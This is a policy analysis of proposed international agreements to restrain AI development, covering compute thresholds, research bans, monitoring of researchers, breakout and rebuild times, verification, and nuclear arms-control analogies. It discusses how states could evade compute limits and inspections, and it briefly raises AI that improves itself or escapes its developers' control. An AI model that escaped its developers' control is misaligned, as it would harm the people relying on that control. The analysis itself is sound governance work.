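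Domestic regulators can update compute thresholds more easily than parties to an international agreement because one authority can decide without a rival's consent. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the European Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act, and that President Biden's 2023 order on AI let the Commerce Secretary update its threshold of 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked the order.

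Negotiators could avoid yearly disputes by agreeing in advance on a schedule that lowers the threshold automatically unless both sides vote to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues discuss a similar idea, a legal threshold based on effective compute adjusted to a base year, much as governments adjust prices for inflation. They object that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

An error in the assumed rate of progress can put the threshold far from the right level within a few years. If the schedule assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate was 1.5-fold, the threshold would be about 18 times lower than necessary after 4.2 years. If the true rate was tenfold, the threshold would be 11 times too high after only two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends calibrating the threshold with broad tests of what models can do, which could correct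 such errors as they appeared. A sensible compromise would be to lower the threshold automatically at the low end of the estimated rates and use tests to justify any faster cuts.

Even a well-calibrated threshold covers only training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a critic, Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper also lists ways around them, such as letting a model reason for longer, which makes it more capable without using more training compute.

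### Banning the research

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" it needs;
- methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, or for evading the thresholds;
- better ways of making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or carry out. Research on applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

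Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the ban besides steady progress. First, efficiency sometimes jumps, possibly with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Second, researchers might find a kind of AI that needs far less compute than current models. *The Closing Window* likewise concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. It rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government can always raise a compute threshold again.

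*Article VIII*, an earlier and broader version of the ban, covered any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using AI. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders. The November text restricts ordinary engineers less, but its word "dramatically" leaves a gap for small improvements that add up. Ten separate improvements of 20 percent, each harmless-looking on its own, would make training about six times as efficient. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made much of their progress in small steps like these.

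In the commentary on the draft, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which is stricter than the article itself. Negotiators would have to choose between the two versions. The stricter one would affect much routine work, since engineers who run permitted models have good commercial reasons to make them cheaper.

### Watching the researchers

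Research on algorithms may need only a few people and a few chips, so it is much harder to detect than a large data centre. Scher and colleagues hope to control it by focusing on the small number of people who matter most. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they are employed, and place auditors inside organisations that might resume it.

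Interviewing 5,000 people once a year means about 20 interviews every working day, which two large governments could manage. Interviewing the 70,000 or so people who attend the top AI conferences would mean about 280 a day. In either case, the interviews might not reveal much, because the draft lets the researcher's own government supervise them, and few scientists on a secret state project would admit it in front of an official from that state.

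The draft would let whistleblowers report in confidence, protect them from retaliation, cancel any contract that required silence, and oblige the parties to offer them and their families asylum. Whistleblowing seems more promising than interviews, at least for large projects, but a project with five loyal researchers could go unnoticed for years.

A government that suspected a secret laboratory could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still spy on each other.

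The draft has another check that does not depend on anyone's honesty. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors read the code before the run starts. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. This would make it hard to use such research in permitted models, though a state could still save its discoveries for a hidden run or for use after leaving the agreement.

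MIRI does not claim to have solved the problem. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of measures as a "kitchen sink approach". *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments may not let foreigners into classified programmes even when they have nothing to hide.

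Monitoring researchers is also effective only as long as people do the research. The 16 H100s that anyone could own without monitoring have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, more than three times what GLM-5.3 needs with its weights rounded to four bits. A small team could use GLM-5.3 as a research assistant without inspectors knowing. If models like this can already find better training methods with little supervision, inspectors who rely on interviews and employment records would miss much of the work.

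### Safety research

MIRI wants the pause to give researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, but safety research and capability research often overlap. Training models on people's preferences, for instance, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A ban on methods that improve general-purpose AI could cover the next such technique.

The draft deals with this partly by exempting safety evaluations and partly through the controlled category, which allows sensitive work to continue under supervision. Researchers would also have plenty to study in existing models. The difficult cases are new training methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Researchers could test these only in small runs until the technical body approved them, and each government might suspect the other of presenting capability research as safety research.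 Some useful safety work would probably be lost. MIRI accepts this loss because it expects the alternative to be extinction, but people who put the risk much lower could reasonably disagree.

### Earlier limits on research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Scher described a ban on AI research as "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid some kinds of research. Historical examples show that such limits are possible, but few were as broad as this one.

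The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons design secret in the United States from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech, and Scher considers the question still open. The Nth Country Experiment showed in the 1960s that the rule had not kept the basic physics secret for long.

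Cryptography is closer to AI, because it too consists of mathematics and code that anybody can copy. Until 1996, the United States restricted its spread by treating it as a weapon under export rules. Scher discusses Bernstein v. United States, in which a court treated code as protected speech, but that case also ended without a Supreme Court ruling. American researchers would certainly challenge a ban on publishing AI methods, and nobody can be confident that the government would win.

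Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for research that combines DNA from different organisms, including a ban on the most dangerous experiments. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, but didn't make them illegal. Cutting public funding would do much less in AI, where private companies pay for most of the important research. Norms might do more, because most researchers would rather have a legal job and the respect of their colleagues. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Governments could make similar offers to AI researchers, at higher salaries.

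A commentary published by the National University of Singapore argues that nuclear arms control succeeded by managing weapons, not by pausing physics research. That is broadly true, though test bans did restrict one kind of research. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their compute thresholds. But the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had excluded underground tests because they were hard to detect. The earlier exclusion suggests negotiators would be more likely to accept limits on large training runs than a ban on research done on laptops and whiteboards.

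The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that governments should concentrate on the most dangerous uses of AI, because knowledge that has spread "cannot be uninvented". This objection applies less to the MIRI draft than to an attempt to recall published methods, because the draft mostly concerns methods that nobody has discovered yet. Controlling uses would also require monitoring what people do with models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder than monitoring who trains them.

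### Limits set by breakout time

The September 2026 proposal to set limits by breakout time borrows the idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb by restricting its enriched uranium and the machines that produce it. For AI, breakout time would be the time needed to get from the best permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

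The target of two to three years includes a wide margin for error, because slow institutions might need a full year to react. The parties could meet it by allowing fewer chips or by allowing only weaker models. For example, if they allowed only a weaker model, they might be able to permit twice as many chips with the same breakout time.

The limits could also fall later. If someone leaked a method that made training more efficient, the body in charge could order the parties to destroy their strongest permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone published a model above the limit, the body could reduce how many chips each party may hold. Cutting chips is the more practical response, since inspectors can count chips but can't prove that a state has deleted its last copy of a model.

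The proposal would begin by destroying at least the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, on the grounds that these models could speed up AI research too much. This alone would not reach the target. By the proposal's estimates, fully self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, and open-weight models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Destroying every closed model would therefore put the parties about 18 to 32 months from danger. Limits on chips and research would have to provide the remaining time, and possibly more, because a team that has built a model before can probably rebuild it faster.

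Iran's breakout time was also much easier to calculate than the time needed to rebuild frontier AI. A given number of machines enriches uranium at a fairly steady rate, and having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up production of the rest, whereas better AI speeds up AI research. The rebuilding estimate also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which experts dispute. In the worked example with 10,000 chips, rebuilding after three years took 2.8 years at 1.5-fold progress and nine and a half months at 3-fold. Both rates are plausible under a ban on large training runs, so the same agreement could comfortably meet a two-year target or miss it by more than a year.

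Scher and colleagues considered having the parties dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, a more drastic way to lengthen breakout time. A country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can track chips well enough without it. Their draft instead requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large clusters before it leaves.

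## Does easier rebuilding undermine deep restraint?

Research bans, falling thresholds and limits on chips are all ways to keep rebuild time from shrinking, and none is sure to work. This gives rise to an argument that deep restraint undermines itself:

1. The longer the limits last, the faster a party can rebuild what it gave up.
2. Faster rebuilding leaves the other side less time to notice and respond.
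3. With less warning, each side is more willing to break out of the agreement, or to hedge by preparing a quick rebuild of its own.
4. The agreement therefore grows weaker by lasting.

If this is right, two parties that obeyed every rule would still be less secure after five years than on the day they signed.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which growing computing power lets a country cheat faster. Each country has to monitor the other closely enough to deter cheating, which becomes harder as the time to respond shrinks. Cooperation fails once monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain an agreement at all. Gan assumed the payoffs, so the dates are only illustrations.

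### Whether rebuilding gets faster

In the worked calculation, five years of continued research cut rebuild time from years to months for a state with few chips and no stored weights, but made no difference to a state that had kept its weights. An agreement that lets a party keep its weights or enormous data centres gives almost no protection to begin with, so it doesn't weaken much with time.

Rebuild time falls most under the agreements that look strongest at signing, in which the parties destroy their weights and keep few chips. A research ban could slow the fall, and lost skills could make rebuild time rise for a state with plenty of chips. The argument's premise that rebuilding gets easier over time is therefore often, but not always, true.

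### Stopping a violation or matching it

Suppose inspectors take three months to notice a secret rebuild, and the other government then needs two months to stop it, perhaps through sanctions or sabotage. It can succeed only if

detection delay + response time < rebuild time

Suppose instead that the other government starts its own rebuild on the day it detects the first one. If both countries take equally long to rebuild, the second finishes later by exactly the detection delay.

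| Rebuild time | Can the other side stop it? | Violator finishes | Other side finishes | Violator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Yes, with 13 months to spare | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| 6 months | Yes, with 1 month to spare | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| 2 months | No | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 months |

Faster rebuilding leaves less time to respond only in the sense that it removes the chance to stop the violation. It doesn't lengthen the violator's lead, so others have just as much time to catch up.

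The lead does change if one side can rebuild faster than the other. Suppose the violator secretly kept its weights and needs two weeks to rebuild, while the honest side has to retrain on the 10,000 chips assumed in the worked calculation. At the start of the agreement, the honest side would be more than eight years behind. After five years of 2-fold yearly progress, it would be less than a year behind. Both figures are too high, because the honest side would buy more chips once the agreement collapsed, but better methods clearly reduce the advantage of hidden weights by making retraining faster.

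Algorithmic progress can also delay detection. When a rebuild needs less compute, a state can do it on fewer chips, and small clusters are harder to find. If inspectors took six months to notice instead of three, the violator's lead would double. Slower detection seems the most plausible way for algorithmic progress to lengthen a lead between equals.

### What a lead of weeks is worth

A lead matters more the faster AI capability compounds. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months puts the violator ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). METR's chart of how long a task models can complete showed a doubling time of about four months. At that rate, a three-month lead would let the violator's models complete tasks 1.7 times as long, which is useful but hardly decisive. The same lead would give a factor of eight if capability doubled every month, and about 8,000 if it doubled every week.

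Progress may also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, with about half the progress in the last three. Under Gan's equations, a country three months behind would trail by about 4 percent of the total progress in month three and by about half in month 18.

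A violator that rebuilds a fairly weak model has therefore gained little so far. Its three-month lead could become very valuable if it kept that lead while both sides raced to build stronger systems, but the other side would have many months to prevent that.

Even a large lead may not be decisive. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that a small lead could compound into a much larger one. But to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country would also have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and they think it is far from clear that AI would make this possible. They add that governments may act on fear of such an advantage whether or not it is real. A country that expects to lose everything might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

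*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes the lead central to an agreement's stability.

In this 2025 paper, the most stable agreement is the one under which defecting first least improves the defector's chance of winning the race. If verification worked almost in real time, a violator might have only hours to do something decisive.

### Noticing in time

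Between equally matched rivals, the surest way to shorten a violator's lead is to detect the violation sooner. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a system which finds a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

Inspectors can't check compliance without learning secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, they may want records of chips, network traffic and the run itself. These records also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

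Better monitoring can also make spying easier. Software that detects forbidden training runs may reveal a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking data, which a rival can store and analyse again with future systems.

Daley's last warning is that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists. Opponents of the ban could also point out that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Experts disagreed about how practical this was, so each side could choose the assumptions that suited it.

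These problems make one another worse. A country that fears spying shares less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Algorithmic progress speeds up this cycle because a training run within the limits may produce a model that the limits were meant to prevent.

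Gan's model includes the resources used for monitoring but not the damage from revealing secrets. If Daley is right about the size of that damage, cooperation could fail earlier than in Gan's example.

Daley wants monitoring systems that collect only evidence of compliance and let the inspected country check what inspectors took away. He also wants experts whom both sides trust to test ways of cheating before negotiators settle into fixed positions. Similar technical work on nuclear tests took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI. Whether these monitoring systems could withstand a state determined to cheat is still conjecture.

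### Deterrence without weapons

Quick rebuilding might make an agreement steadier, because a cheater would know that others could soon match it. *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (Ford 2010) traces this idea to a 1946 American plan to put nuclear facilities under international control. If one government seized the facilities on its territory, others could seize theirs and build weapons too.

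Jonathan Schell, who developed the idea in *The Abolition*, wanted states to give up nuclear weapons without a world police force. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he relied on each nation knowing that "a breakdown of the agreement would be to no one's advantage". In *Reaching Zero*, published in The Nation, he argued that the knowledge that lets a cheat build a bomb also lets everyone else respond in kind. Mike the Mad Biologist's *Sunday Sermon* (2007) reprints a passage from another of Schell's books that describes this surviving knowledge as a source of reassurance as much as of danger.

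In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell also thought that if a great power such as Russia broke the agreement, the United States could respond only by rearming. On this view, a world that had forgotten how to make nuclear weapons would be in more danger from a state that had hidden a few.

The economist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, feared a race instead. He thought having the bomb was a matter of degree, best judged by how many weapons a government could produce and how quickly. He wrote that Switzerland did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In a disarmed world, a dozen countries might keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of their rivals' nuclear facilities to attack.

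Schelling expected every responsible government to start rearming as soon as a major war looked likely, because it would assume the others were doing the same. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' facilities or demand their surrender. He recognised that governments might deter rearmament by promising to match it, and imagined an emergency agreement to rearm together up to a small, inspected arsenal. But he thought the urge to strike first would be stronger.

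In *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, Ford (2011) began with some hope for Schell's idea but ended up closer to Schelling's view. Ford expected a "racing race", in which countries compete to rearm faster and cut corners on safety. He also noted that an enemy could stop a disarmed state from rebuilding usable weapons at many points, such as by destroying an assembly plant, a store of nuclear material or a port.

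Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, thought Schelling exaggerated what a few bombs could do, arguing that destroying cities has never won a war and that small numbers of nuclear weapons are not very good at defeating armies. Great powers would also have disarmed only after improving their relations and agreeing on a quick conventional response to cheating. This makes a panic less likely, though relations could deteriorate after signing.

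History gives some support to both Schell and Schelling. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that reciprocity was essential to compliance with the laws of war. States held back largely because they feared retaliation in kind. But a violation by one side almost always led to one by the other. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

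For AI, much depends on whether the first country to rebuild could stop its rival from doing the same. A nuclear weapon can destroy a factory, whereas a rebuilt AI model might help its owner hack a rival's data centre but could hardly reach a weight file on a disk in a safe. A state that can restore a stored model on a few racks is therefore a much worse target for a first strike than one that needs months of training in one large data centre.

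An AI version of Schell's proposal would let both sides openly keep their weights under seal. The weights would be much easier to preserve than a dormant weapons industry, which depends on people who retire and forget their skills. Both sides would have to accept that either could have its old model back within days or weeks.

### Stored-up progress

Opponents of an AI pause make the related argument that chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, and developers would use several years of improvements at once when it ended. Such a sudden jump could be dangerous because researchers learn to make AI safe partly by studying each model before developers build a slightly stronger one.

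The earlier estimates give a rough size for this overhang. If methods improved 2-fold a year and chips kept improving at their recent rate, after five years a developer could do about 235 times as much for the same money. Normally, training compute grows about fourfold a year and methods improve about threefold, which makes 12-fold together. The overhang would therefore equal a little over two years of normal progress. If the agreement also froze chips and held progress in methods to 1.1-fold a year, the overhang would equal about ten weeks.

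AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls the usual form of the argument "far too strong". A jump requires that the limits end suddenly or someone evades them, and that developers can then catch up with where they would have been. They are unlikely to catch up fully. A very large training run goes better if the team did one a tenth of the size the year before. A pause also deprives companies of revenue, investment, staff and user data that would have helped them progress.

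Limits could still end suddenly if a court struck them down, a government panicked about a rival, or the agreement expired. Finke adds that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a burst of work. AI Impacts suggests using safety audits or a gradually rising ceiling instead of a limit that ends on a set date.

Overhang also affects whether the agreement lasts that long. The more unused progress has built up, the more the first party to leave can gain from it.

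### What the time could buy

A shrinking margin may be acceptable if the parties use the time well. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been, and a 12-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. Gan chose these numbers to match judgements in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are not evidence that a pause works. But they show that, for someone who thinks the danger is that large, even an agreement lasting a year or two could be well worth having.

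Some uses of the time would also make the agreement last longer. Gan finds that cooperation is sustainable for 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both countries commit to safety research and can verify that the other is doing it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Working on verification early in a pause, while the margin is still wide, could therefore make up for some of the later loss.

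However, the time gained through deep restraint may be less useful than the time gained through a pause at the frontier. AI Impacts thinks time for safety work is more valuable when AI is close to the dangerous level, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. Under deep restraint, researchers would have more years but weaker models.

### Countries outside the agreement

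Easier rebuilding probably matters most for countries that never agreed to the limits. They have given nothing up, so what matters is how soon they could build a dangerous system for the first time, using published models and methods. Better methods save the most time for states with few chips, because the great powers could have built the system quickly anyway, and this erodes the great powers' advantage.

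Lamberth and Scharre observe that the more widely a technology spreads, the more countries an agreement needs. Cold War treaties were easier in this respect because two superpowers could settle most questions between themselves. A post introducing a July 2026 paper on enforcement, *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training-run size below which governments can no longer enforce the rules. As methods improve, dangerous systems can be built with smaller training runs, which brings them closer to that point.

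The threat to match a violation may also fail to deter outsiders. Ford gives the example of a country that fears a neighbour's much stronger army. The country might build nuclear weapons even if this led distant powers to rearm, because it would otherwise face the neighbour without them. A small state or a criminal group might likewise have its own reasons to want advanced AI. The two great powers could respond by rebuilding their systems, but that would end the restraint they had agreed on.

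They can also put far more pressure on a small country than on each other, and they can control the supply of new chips. *AI Breakout Time* points out that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. ASML produces about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. An outsider would therefore have to rely mostly on chips it already owned or could smuggle, or on less advanced ones.

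### Whether shallower limits escape the problem

Rivals could freeze AI at its present level and both keep their best models. A hidden copy would then be no advantage, and their engineers would stay in better practice than if they gave models up. But in Gan's model of such a pause, cooperation still becomes harder to sustain as the pause goes on.

A freeze also leaves less distance between permitted and dangerous AI. *AI Breakout Time* argues that the last fifth of the way would take less time than the fifth before it, and Gan's equations have the same pattern. At full speed, the first fifth takes nearly ten months and the last takes about three weeks. By this measure, deep restraint gives much more warning at the start, even if it later shrinks.

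Weaker agreements can avoid the problem by not limiting capability. Daley discusses one in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them, but may keep building stronger models. This would reduce surprises, and it might suit both countries if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs recommends rules that help a country even if its rival ignores them, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a direct line open for crises. These measures would not weaken as rebuilding got easier, but they would not stop anyone from building a system that its own developers could not control.

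### When the argument succeeds

The outcome depends on how long a lead has to be before it is decisive, as well as on rebuild time. With three months to detect a violation and two to stop it, two equal rivals face these possibilities:

| Rebuild time | Lead needed for a decisive advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 months | Any | The other side can stop the violation |
| 5 months or less | More than 3 months | The other side can't stop it but can match it in time |
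| 5 months or less | 3 months or less | The violator can win |

The argument succeeds if the passage of time puts the parties in the last row. Gan gives a similar condition for countries of equal capability. The agreement holds only if a cheating country would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

In the worked calculation, six months of preparation kept rebuild time above five months no matter how much the methods improved. Inspectors who noticed a violation within three months could therefore always stop it, but only barely. However, gathering staff and data uses few chips, so inspectors might notice nothing until training began. If training took only a few days, they would notice too late to stop it.

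Faster detection could keep the parties out of the last row even if rebuilding became very quick. Strict limits on both chips and research would also help by keeping rebuilding slow. The danger is greatest if inspectors can't find small clusters and AI improves so fast that a few weeks are decisive.

Neither government would know how long a lead must be to be decisive, and each would have reason to prepare for the worst. Preparation can be as simple as copying a file and keeping a small team employed, so it could begin on the first day, before rebuild time had fallen at all.
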